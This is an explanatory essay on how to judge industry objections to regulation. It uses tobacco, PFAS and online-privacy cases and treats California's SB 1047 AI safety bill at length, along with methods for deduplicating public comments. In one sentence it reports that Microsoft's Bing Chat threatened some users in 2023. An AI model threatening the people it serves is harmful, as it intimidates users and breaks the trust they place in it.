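# Supporting the goal, opposing the rule: how to judge objections to technology regulation

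## What it means to support a goal and oppose the rule

Companies and trade associations facing a new regulation often say they support its goal and object only to how it would work. This position is common in disputes over public health, the environment, consumer protection and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Anyone who responds to such an objection, whether a regulator, a legislator or a reporter, has to work out the reason for it. The objector may have found a real defect that a better rule would avoid, or may oppose any effective rule and claim to support the goal because that is a more polite way to object.

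The goal of a policy is the result its makers want, such as fewer young smokers. The mechanism is the legal or technical means they choose to achieve it, such as a ban, an exposure limit or an audit.

A person can sincerely support a goal and oppose a particular way of pursuing it. Suppose a town wants to stop cars from hitting children on a residential street, and proposes speed humps. A resident with two children opposes the humps because ambulances use the street to reach the hospital and every hump would slow them down. She would support a speed camera instead. Her view is consistent, and if she is right about the ambulances, her objection gives the town information it needs.

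Goals can be narrow or broad, though, so "we share the goal" can mean different things. Reducing collisions on one street is part of road safety, which is part of public health, and almost nobody opposes public health. An endorsement means more when the goal it names is closer to what the rule would do.

### The same position in four fields

In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning menthol as a characterising flavour in cigarettes. It argued in *Tobacco Product Standard for Menthol in Cigarettes* (2022) that menthol makes cigarettes more appealing and easier to use, particularly for the young. British American Tobacco replied that "there are more effective routes to deliver tobacco harm reduction than banning menthol" (Hammond, *4 Tobacco Suppliers Weigh In on FDA's Proposed Menthol Ban*, 2022).

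The chemical industry took a similar position on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals for which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set drinking-water limits in 2024. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main US trade association, wrote in *ACC Comments on Update to PFAS Drinking Water Standard* (2025) that the question is "not whether to regulate specific substances but how to best do ...".

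In privacy, the mechanism came from a company. Microsoft announced in May 2012 that its new browser would by default send a "Do Not Track" signal, which asks websites not to follow the user's browsing. Rothenberg, the head of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body for online advertising, objected to the default. He wrote in *"Do Not Track" Set to "On" By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012) that his organisation was "committed to empowering consumers with meaningful choice".

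The AI case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Business groups asked the governor to veto it. They agreed that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were critical, but the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) said the bill had "missed the mark entirely in how it has chosen to get there".

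These four endorsements differ in how close they come to the rule. The American Chemistry Council backed a drinking-water standard for two named PFAS compounds, which is fairly specific, though it gave no number. British American Tobacco backed "harm reduction". In the tobacco industry, this usually means moving smokers to less harmful nicotine products, which the company sells. The FDA wanted fewer young people to start smoking and more smokers to quit. In the same statement, the company denied that menthol affects starting, dependence or quitting, so it endorsed a related goal but disputed the problem the rule was meant to solve.

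### Four explanations

An observer has to choose between four explanations of such a statement, bearing in mind that more than one can hold at once.

The simplest is that the objection is true and the objector believes it, as with the resident and the ambulances.

Another possibility is that the objector is sincere but biased by self-interest. People who would pay for a rule see its costs in detail, commission studies of them and talk mostly to others who would pay, while the benefits go to strangers. Water utilities, which would have to filter PFAS out of the supply, may be an example. Their professional body, the American Water Works Association (2024), said that it supported strong standards but disputed the costs of the EPA's rule. Even if its members' estimates turned out too high, they could have been sincere.

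Saying that one supports a goal but opposes the rule may also be a tactic. The best evidence comes from tobacco, because litigation in the United States made more than 14 million internal industry documents public. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analyses 65 papers on the industry's campaigns against tobacco taxes and marketing restrictions. Companies first tried to defeat a policy. If they failed, they tried to delay or weaken it, or to prevent later rules, and once a rule was in force they tried to overturn or avoid it. Offering a milder alternative could help defeat a policy. In Uzbekistan in 1994, British American Tobacco succeeded in replacing planned legislation with a voluntary advertising code.

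It is unclear how far this carries over to other industries. Many of the 65 papers are historical, and most concern rich countries. The researchers also started from a critical position, rejecting an assumption they attribute to the business scholars Hillman and Hitt that companies and governments deal openly with each other and so arrive at better policy. Their position seems reasonable for tobacco, given what the documents contain, but it is a poor one to adopt for every industry before examining the evidence.

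The last explanation is that the wording is a compromise within a coalition. Fourteen organisations signed the California Chamber of Commerce's letter, including associations of advertisers, land-title companies, market researchers and venture capitalists. A member that wants a better bill and a member that wants no bill can both sign "we support AI safety, but not like this", and it may be the only statement they can both sign. The letter shows some of this tension. Its signatories call AI safety efforts critical and say that the threats do not appear imminent, but they also object that the bill would leave dangerous smaller models unchecked. Signatories of another veto letter, published by the trade association NetChoice (2024), described themselves as coming from "across the ideological spectrum". They shared the view that the bill regulated the development of models when it should have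 regulated their misuse. The question of what such a coalition "really wants" may have no answer, because its members want different things.

Groups with no product to sell take the same position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, opposed the European Commission's 2022 proposal to make messaging services scan for child sexual abuse material, arguing that scanning would destroy the privacy of everyone's messages. It did not object to the goal of protecting children. The American Civil Liberties Union and some other groups objected that a ban on menthol cigarettes would disproportionately affect Black and Brown communities, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. FDA pushes ahead with move to ban menthol cigarettes*. The African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council supported the ban out of concern for the same communities, arguing that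 tobacco companies had targeted them with menthol products for decades.

An objection is harder to dismiss as an industry script when such groups also raise it, but their presence does not prove that it is independent of the industry. Ulucanlar and colleagues quote a 1989 Philip Morris document that planned for the company to speak at times in its own name, at times as independent scientists and at times as "the smoker".

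### Why a statement of support settles little

A company can declare support for a goal without committing to any limit, date or budget, and it remains free to fight the rule by every available means. In June 2024 the American Chemistry Council and the National Association of Manufacturers asked a federal court to review the PFAS limits (*Petition for Review*, 2024). Eleven months later the American Chemistry Council said it shared the goal of safe drinking water.

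In *Let Them Drink PFAS*, the environmental group NRDC saw hypocrisy in the lawsuits that the chemical industry and water utilities brought against the rule, given their public commitment to safe water. The facts it cites don't prove hypocrisy, since someone who wanted a sound and lawful standard might also sue over one that seemed unsound or unlawful. The lawsuits do show that the commitment didn't stop either group from challenging the rule.

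The other difficulty is that sincere and strategic objectors both say they support the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 out of 100 objectors of each kind open by declaring their support. An observer then can't use the declaration to tell them apart. Strategic objectors have good reason to declare support about as often as sincere ones do, because the declaration works only as long as it sounds like what a sincere objector would say.

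Declaring support for a rule's goal conveys some information, because not all objectors do it. In the statement that Hammond reported, the cigar maker Swisher did not say it shared the purpose of the FDA's flavour rules. It said that youth cigar use was already at an all-time low, that the rule would restrict adults' choices, and that the agency should suspend its work. When an objector does endorse the goal, others can at least hold it to that commitment.

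An endorsement is more informative when it includes something the speaker can later be held to, such as a number, a date or a text the speaker would accept. The California Chamber of Commerce did this to a limited extent when it said its coalition would support "something similar" in California through an executive order or a bill the following year.

### Motive and truth are separate questions

An objector's sincerity doesn't settle whether the objection is sound. Suppose the complaint that speed humps slow ambulances had come from the owner of a delivery firm, who cares about his vans and mentions ambulances because they make a better argument. The humps would still slow the ambulances by the same number of seconds.

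A technical objection is a claim that the mechanism cannot work, costs too much or does harm, and its truth does not depend on who makes it. A strategic objection is one that the objector raises mainly to delay, weaken or stop a rule, whether or not it is true. An objection can be both. In their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), the technology trade associations SIIA and CTA argued that the bill assumed there were standards for measuring the risks of advanced AI models when there were none. Their members had money at stake, but an outsider could check whether such standards existed in August 2024.

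A familiar argument can still be correct. Altria, another cigarette maker, warned that a menthol ban would push sales into criminal markets. The claim that a policy will increase illicit trade is among the most common in Ulucanlar and colleagues' taxonomy, with examples from 14 sources. Its frequency is a good reason to ask Altria for evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning was false. A regulator could test the warning against the experience of Canada and the European Union, which already had similar bans.

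Whether an objection is true matters for deciding whether to change the rule. The objector's motive matters for deciding how far to trust claims that only the company can check, and for predicting whether an amendment would end the opposition or just lead to another complaint. A regulator who looks only at motive will sometimes dismiss a correct warning. But if the regulator ignores motive, it may spend years fixing defects in the rule for an objector who will never be satisfied.

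### Where objections enter

People can object to a rule at any stage. While a legislature considers a bill, they submit testimony and letters, which lawmakers may ignore. After a bill becomes law, an agency often has to write the detailed rules, and it may consult informally or publish an early call for information before proposing them. Objectors can comment on the proposal, challenge the final rule in court, and then argue with inspectors over what compliance requires.

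The central stage of rulemaking in the United States is notice and comment, which *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) explains. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, the data it relied on and its legal authority. Anyone may then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, though the comment period for a complex rule may last 180 days or more. The agency may then drop the rule, revise it or go ahead. If it issues a final rule, it must publish a response to the major criticisms and explain why it did not choose other alternatives. A court can later set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped the procedure or acted arbitrarily.

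The proposal, the supporting material and the comments go into a public file called the docket. The EPA's *Glossary of Docket-Related Terms* defines a docket as a collection of documents related to a rulemaking or other action. The menthol proposal's docket number is FDA-2021-N-1349.

An agency has to base its conclusions on the evidence and arguments in the record, and may not decide by counting the comments for and against a rule. This probably explains much of why objections are put in technical terms. A commenter who says only "we would rather not" gives the agency nothing to answer, but a claim that nobody can meet the limit by the deadline calls for a reply, and a weak reply may help a later lawsuit. Everyone therefore has an incentive to use technical language, whatever their reasons for objecting.

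It also takes time, and the delay itself is useful to an opponent. British American Tobacco described FDA rulemaking in 2022 as a "multiyear, multistep process". The FDA never finished the menthol rule, and a new administration withdrew it on 21 January 2025, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Flavoured and Menthol Tobacco in the US*.

Another objection is about who should make the rule. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted a role for government in regulating AI but said that the California bill would duplicate federal efforts. This argument is often tied to the prospect of preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) explains that Congress can preempt state law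 expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication. Courts find implied preemption when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states, when nobody could obey both laws, or when a state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Congress can also protect chosen kinds of state law with a savings clause.

Both sides of the debate over preemption have serious arguments. Supporters point to the burden of conflicting state rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value state experiments and local accountability, and want state courts to be able to compensate people whom federal rules fail to protect. But preemption can get rid of a rule without anyone having to argue against its goal. Ulucanlar and colleagues list preemption among the tobacco industry's methods of foreclosure. In the 1980s and 1990s, the industry used state laws to stop American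 localities from passing stronger tobacco controls.

Much therefore depends on what the higher level of government puts in place of the laws it removes, as two drafts in Congress show. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that would preempt state AI laws for three years, and one safety group said that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A company that opposes state laws because it wants a single national standard should find the Senate draft easier to accept than would a company that wants no standard.

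## Break the objection into claims that can be checked

A letter opposing a rule usually mixes several kinds of claim, sometimes in one sentence, so the first step is to separate them. For example, a resident might write that speed humps "will slow ambulances, cost far more than the council thinks, and should wait for the county's traffic study". Someone with a stopwatch can test the claim about ambulances this week. Builders' quotes would help with the claim about cost, but only the final bills will settle it. Whether the town should wait depends on what the study could find and on how many children cars will hit in the meantime.

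Most objections to technology rules belong to one of six types.

| Type of claim | What would settle it | When that evidence could exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technically impossible | A product or prototype that meets the requirement, or a demonstration that none can | Often before the rule takes effect |
| Too costly | The accounts of companies that comply | After compliance; until then there are only forecasts and experience with similar rules |
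| Harmful side effects | Results in places with a similar rule, compared with places without one | Before the rule if another country or state went first, otherwise years after it |
| Too vague | Several competent readers applying the text to the same case | Immediately, though courts may have to settle the remaining doubts |
| Wrong level of government | Case law on who has the power; the other government's record and pending bills on who is likely to act | The record is available now, a court ruling only after someone sues |
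| Too early | An agreed finding that would justify acting, and someone able to look for it | Possibly never, if nobody has to collect it |

A feasibility claim is a statement about whether companies can meet a requirement by a given date at a bearable cost. A claim that meeting it is impossible is one kind. A single working product refutes such a claim, but proving it is much harder because past failures may only mean that nobody had a strong reason to succeed. It helps to ask what date and cost the objector is assuming. "We cannot do this" often means "we cannot do this by January", which a later deadline would fix.

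The first step is to check whether the rule contains the requirement being objected to. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, which no developer could do. But the text that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks. The letter attacked a provision called the "limited duty exemption", which is missing from the final bill's definitions and duties, so its objection may have been stronger against an earlier draft.

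When someone objects that the wrong level of government is making a rule, evidence can show whether Congress is likely to act, but how much weight local self-government deserves is a question of values.

"Too early" is the hardest type of objection to test, because an objector can repeat it at any date. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) prints three unattributed quotations and invites readers to guess their sources. One is from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress writing about SB 1047 in 2024. All three quotations are claims that the evidence does not yet justify acting. As with Altria's warning about illicit trade, the resemblance doesn't settle whether the 2024 letter was right.

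The better argument from Casper and colleagues is that AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A rule that makes companies document their tests and report incidents would produce this kind of evidence, and waiting does not. Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation, which requires companies to look for risks and report them, from substantive regulation, which sets what companies must do about those risks. "Too early" is a much weaker objection to process regulation, although documentation has costs too. They also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp, since some of the academics they criticise wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

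### Hirschman's three arguments

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed that opponents of reform keep returning to the same few arguments. In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) sorted two centuries of these arguments into three groups, and he developed the scheme in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. The perversity argument is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its makers want. The futility argument is that it will change nothing that matters, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger an earlier, valuable achievement.

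He also explained that when public opinion favours a goal, attacking it is hopeless, so opponents often "endorse it, sincerely or otherwise" and then argue that the measure is badly designed.

All three arguments appear in the letters against SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) made a perversity argument when it said that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts and so weaken the country's protection against AI risks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a futility argument when it called the benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons. Nearly every opponent warned that the bill would endanger American leadership in AI. This is a jeopardy argument in a loose sense, since Hirschman meant danger to earlier reforms.

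In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) proposes testing all three arguments as hypotheses. He describes a case in which perversity may be real. Some employers automatically enrol workers in a pension plan at a default contribution of 3 percent of pay. More workers then save, but some who would have chosen a higher rate stay at 3 percent, and the legal scholars Bubb and Pildes argue that total saving often falls.

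Sunstein also placed some critics of such gentle measures in Hirschman's scheme. Two of them, Chater and Loewenstein (2022), replied in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended* that they wanted larger reforms and that saying a measure backfires is not reactionary when it is true.

Reformers have stock arguments too. The Resilience Alliance's *Hirschman's Rhetoric of Reaction* quotes the pairs of opposing arguments in Hirschman's book. The reformer answers that failing to act will bring disaster, that old and new reforms will strengthen each other, and that history is on the reform's side. These claims also need testing. For example, the AI company Anthropic warned in August 2024 that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away. This warning of imminent disaster includes a time frame, so anyone can compare it with what has happened by August 2027.

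### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

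The developer of such a model had these main duties:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol described how the company would test for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it would use. The company had to publish a redacted copy.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.
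- From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to file an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive.
- It had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The bill would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify their customers. It would not have applied where federal law preempted it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so forecasts about its effects remain untested.

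### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the bill passed the Assembly. It supported the goal of safely developing and deploying frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It opposed the bill mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate such models.

On this point, OpenAI argued that federal agencies had more expertise in national security and that a single national policy would work better than a patchwork of state laws. It did not argue that California lacked the legal power to act. One way to check this argument is to look at the federal measures OpenAI proposed instead. It pointed to AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills in Congress it had endorsed. As OpenAI described them, the bills would support the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access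 to AI research resources and strengthen AI education. On that description, none would require a developer to test a model or publish a safety plan.

The complaint that SB 1047 would lead to a patchwork of state laws is stronger. Congress could have overridden the bill with a federal law at any time, but until it did, other states could have passed conflicting laws. Anyone can check how much their bills conflicted.

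OpenAI's warning about scarce experts can also be partly checked. The bill would have created a nine-member board with one seat each for an expert in weapons of mass destruction, in AI safety and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. State agencies and auditors would have needed more specialists, so the worry has some basis, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many they would need.

It also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but gave no number or date for either forecast. Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. If he was right, a company would have gained little by moving.

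Andreessen Horowitz had already disputed this reading. It pointed out that nothing in the bill limited its scope to developers who did business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The final text's definition of a developer doesn't mention California either. A court would probably have had to decide whether the reading was correct.

Wiener's main reply was that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This is nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the new board, but it objected to a state running them, not to what they required. It would have objected to a stricter or looser bill for the same reason, so no amendment could have resolved the objection without changing the bill's subject. OpenAI thanked Wiener's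 staff for several months of engagement, and it may have raised specific provisions in private.

### Anthropic's requests, and what it got

Four weeks earlier, on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "Support if Amended". In California, "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended" are formal positions for groups whose stance on a bill depends on stated changes.

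Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July version, the state could sue a company for large penalties because its safety protocol fell short of the required standards, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the standards should be. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a similar policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted the state to require a protocol, let the company decide its contents, and make the company share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

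The table compares some of its requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
| --- | --- |
| End pre-harm enforcement, except over missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly. Penalties based on training cost required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek a court order over any violation |
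| Count the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Yes, but another agency and the new board received some of its powers |
| Delete the rules on uniform pricing of computing power | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Delete the customer checks for computing clusters | No |
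| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | No |

In July, Anthropic had said that it might or might not support the bill if it got only some of the changes it wanted. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable. It still worried about how the state would direct the auditors, and about court orders before any harm had occurred.

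So Anthropic changed its judgement when the text changed. In a letter that CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published two days later, a coalition of trade groups acknowledged that the amendments touched on some concerns, including perjury, but remained opposed because it said most of the core problems were still there. An objector could sincerely hold that position, since the coalition's chief complaint was that developers would be liable for harm from models that other people built on theirs, and the perjury amendment didn't change that.

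Anthropic also indicated roughly how long its "too early" argument might apply, telling Newsom that more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two to three years, once best practices were better established. The early end of that range was August 2026, so a legislator can now ask the company whether it still thinks such rules would be too early.

### Complaints about open models

Several opponents worried about open-source models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that the bill's requirements would be "perhaps impossible to comply with" for such models, but it didn't name a requirement that nobody could meet.

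The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta launched, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer loses control of a model once other people have downloaded it, so it cannot shut down their copies. This is correct, and a rule that required developers to shut down those copies would have had a serious defect. But the bill that passed defined a full shutdown as covering only the models and modified versions that the developer controlled, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly reassured open-source users on this point.

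The bill still barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version of it, would cause a critical harm. This test would have been harder to pass for a company that publishes its model, because it cannot watch for misuse and cut off a customer the way a company that runs its model on its own servers can. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source AI, supported the goal of responsible AI and asked Wiener to change the bill so that it would not harm the open-source community.

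In a later statement supporting a veto, the AI Alliance said its concerns remained. It wrote of "undue burdens" on open-source development and did not mention the shutdown requirement. Its objection had shifted from a claim that compliance was impossible to claims about burdens and side effects, which cannot be settled by reading the bill.

The letter that Andreessen Horowitz sent on 2 August was far more detailed. The firm called Wiener's aim "a laudable goal, to be sure" and then attacked his bill almost clause by clause. Its points vary in quality:

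- It said that the $100 million threshold was largely meaningless, since the training costs of even early-stage startups routinely exceeded it. Its evidence was that several startups had raised more than $100 million from investors. The bill counted the cost of computing power for training a single model, which is a different figure.
- It warned that a state agency could shift the thresholds. The final bill did let an agency change the number of computing operations, but it fixed the $100 million figure in law, apart from adjustments for inflation. A newly trained model had to exceed both to be covered.
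- It objected that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury. The legislature removed this.
- It feared that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests. The final bill exempted the safety protocols and audit reports from such requests.

The firm also shared SIIA and CTA's complaint that safety standards were missing, but Anthropic worried that the state would write standards too soon, so one amendment could hardly satisfy both objections.

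### Are specific objections more sincere?

Anthropic listed its amendments while OpenAI kept to generalities, but this difference doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was sincere or that OpenAI was stalling. The Decoder reports that two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, drew much the same contrast between the companies, praising Anthropic for naming its concerns and suggesting changes, and accusing OpenAI of scare tactics.

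A specific objection is some evidence that the objector supports the goal, because it can be refuted and because a legislature may grant the request, which is awkward for someone who wanted no bill at all. But Andreessen Horowitz was as specific as Anthropic, and the final bill met at least two of its complaints. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* still listed the firm among the opponents after the amendments. A firm with good lawyers can produce specific objections whatever its motives. Specific objections are useful mainly because a legislature can check them and sometimes fix the problem, as California's did with perjury.

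General objections can also be principled. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee (2024), wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. She had no AI product to sell, but her committee has jurisdiction over AI, so she may have wanted to protect its authority. She may also have believed that Congress should write the rules for a national security problem.

Anthropic partly agreed with her. In August it wrote that the federal government might, in theory, be best placed to handle catastrophic risks, but that it doubted Congress would act in time. A year later it endorsed another California bill, SB 53, for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic started from similar views about who should regulate but reached different conclusions about SB 1047. Much of their disagreement was about what to do while Congress had passed nothing. It is therefore fair to ask an objector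 who prefers federal rules which federal duties it would accept, and what should happen if Congress never imposes them.

Detailed amendments need their own test, because an amendment can look like an improvement and still remove most of a bill's force. One test is to ask what the amended rule would require of the least careful company it covers. Suppose a developer publishes a two-page protocol that promises very little, and then follows it. Under the July version of SB 1047, the state could have sued for large penalties. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could have acted if a catastrophic risk was imminent, but otherwise it would have had no say over the protocol's contents until a catastrophe occurred. Under the final bill, an auditor would have reported the weakness, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to order improvements.

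Anthropic had reasons for its approach. A state agency might have enforced the wrong precautions, and the threat of liability gives companies an incentive to find better ones. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, and a lawsuit comes too late for people who have died. Anthropic's letter was specific, and the company's later conduct suggests it meant what it wrote. But its proposed amendments would have removed most of the state's power to act against a weak safety plan before a catastrophe.

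## Read the comment record

A US federal agency has to answer significant comments, unlike the legislators who received the letters about SB 1047. Levin (2025) traces how the Supreme Court came to treat this as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs rulemaking. If the agency finishes the rule, an outsider can compare what each objector asked for with how the agency replied and what it changed.

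Most dockets are short. ACUS advises federal agencies on procedure, and a speaker at its *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* put the median at about 12 comments per rule and the most common number at zero. One person can read 12 comments in an afternoon, but a few rules attract hundreds of thousands, and reviewing those requires a method.

### Remove the copies and find their authors

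The FDA's proposals to ban menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars drew 246,808 comments. Andrea Villanti of Rutgers University and her colleagues analysed all of them for a study in JAMA Network Open. Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* describes the study. *United States* (2026), from France's National Committee Against Smoking, gives more detail on the method.

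The researchers first deleted exact duplicates. They then read a random sample of 3,000 comments, found 17 form letters and noted the typical wording of each. Next, they used software to discard any comment that was too similar to another, which caught letters whose senders had changed a few words. Two people independently coded the arguments in the remaining comments, and they mostly agreed.

| | Menthol cigarettes | Flavoured cigars |
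| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments received | 175,285 | 71,523 |
| Share that were form letters | 97% | 93% |
| Unique comments | 3,342 | 1,432 |
| Unique comments opposing the ban | 96% | 99% |
| Unique comments citing lost revenue or sales | 35% | 49% |
| Unique comments citing an illicit market | 25% | 38% |

About 46 percent of the menthol form letters contained text that the researchers could trace to tobacco companies. Reynolds American, which British American Tobacco owns, ran a campaign called "Own It, Voice It" that produced 54,835 of these letters, and Altria's campaigns produced about 22,600. An earlier study in the same project found that, in such campaigns, companies emailed their customers during the comment period and sent them to websites with menus of prewritten arguments. Each site assembled a personalised letter from the customer's choices and submitted it to the FDA.

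The most common template was written in the voice of a local shopkeeper. The docket on cigars received 51,146 copies of it, although the text was only about menthol cigarettes.

These figures show that the number of comments was a poor guide to how many people had thought about the rule. They don't show that the public supported it, since nearly all the unique comments opposed it too. Commenters are not a random sample, and in this case the companies had urged their own customers to write. Someone who sends a form letter may also fully agree with it.

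Advocacy groups also organise form letters, so a large share of copies doesn't by itself reveal an industry campaign. *Public Pressure*, a study of why agencies sometimes get so much mail, argues that researchers should attribute each letter to the lobbying effort it supports. In the menthol docket, the "Own It, Voice It" letters would therefore get one entry, listing Reynolds American as the organiser and 54,835 submissions. The number is worth keeping because some scholars want agencies to give large volumes of comments more weight as expressions of public opinion, as the Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* recommends.

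Removing the copies also helps in judging an agency's reasons for delay. In April 2024 the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, cited the "immense amount of feedback" when he postponed the menthol rule. But without the copies, the feedback consisted of 17 templates and 4,774 unique texts, which a small team could have read in a few weeks. Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Bans on Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (2025) more plausibly attributes the delay to political pressure from key constituencies before the 2024 election. Some of that pressure came from groups worried about how the ban would affect Black communities.

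Deciding how similar two letters must be to count as copies takes judgement. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) removed near-copies from dockets on AI. For each pair of texts, they counted the character deletions and insertions needed to turn one into the other, divided that count by the texts' combined length, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. If two letters of 1,000 characters differ only in the sender's job description, which takes up 20 characters in each, turning one into the other takes 20 deletions and 20 insertions, so the score is 1 − 40/2,000, or 0.98. Tran and colleagues treated pairs above 0.90 as copies. A lower threshold catches more reworded templates, but it may also discard short letters that two people wrote independently.

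AI will make copied comments harder to find. During a European Commission consultation on tobacco law, Philip Morris International offered customers of Dutch tobacconists an AI tool that generated comments against stricter rules. The National Committee Against Smoking reports an analysis that attributed 71 percent of the Dutch contributions to the tool. An AI model can word every letter differently, so software that looks for shared sentences may miss the campaign. The Rutgers researchers recommend that comment platforms record the website each submission came from, which would help identify campaigns even when the wording varies.

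The next step is to identify the remaining commenters. In the menthol docket, 99 percent of the submissions lacked the sender's category, state or country. The bulk data on EPA comments omit the name of the sender's organisation, so Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, had to infer from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it. They labelled 28.6 percent of comments as organisational using a permissive criterion, but only 14.4 percent using a stricter one. Any statistic about "industry comments" depends on choices like these. For the few commenters who matter most to a rule, it is better to look up by hand who funds them and what their members sell.

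### Code each claim

After removing the copies, a reader can split each remaining letter into claims, using the six types from the previous section. Tobacco Reporter's *Strong Opposition to FDA Flavor Bans* quotes a Florida tobacco retailer who told the FDA that the menthol ban would "directly impact my bottom line". The retailer added that menthol cigarettes make up 36 percent of US cigarette sales, and that the people who buy them also buy petrol and food.

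This is a claim that the rule costs too much. The market share is roughly right, but it is a national figure, and the retailer's own sales records would be better evidence. The loss would also depend on what menthol smokers did after the ban. Some might switch to ordinary cigarettes, which the shop also sells. Others might buy menthol cigarettes illegally, and the shop's loss would then be a cost of the mechanism. If they quit smoking, the shop would lose sales because the rule had achieved its goal, and any other policy that worked equally well would cost the shop as much.

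A coder should therefore record which loss a commenter means. About a third of the unique menthol comments mentioned lost revenue, and some of those commenters may really have been objecting to fewer people smoking. A shopkeeper is entitled to object to that, but that objection isn't a reason to prefer a different mechanism.

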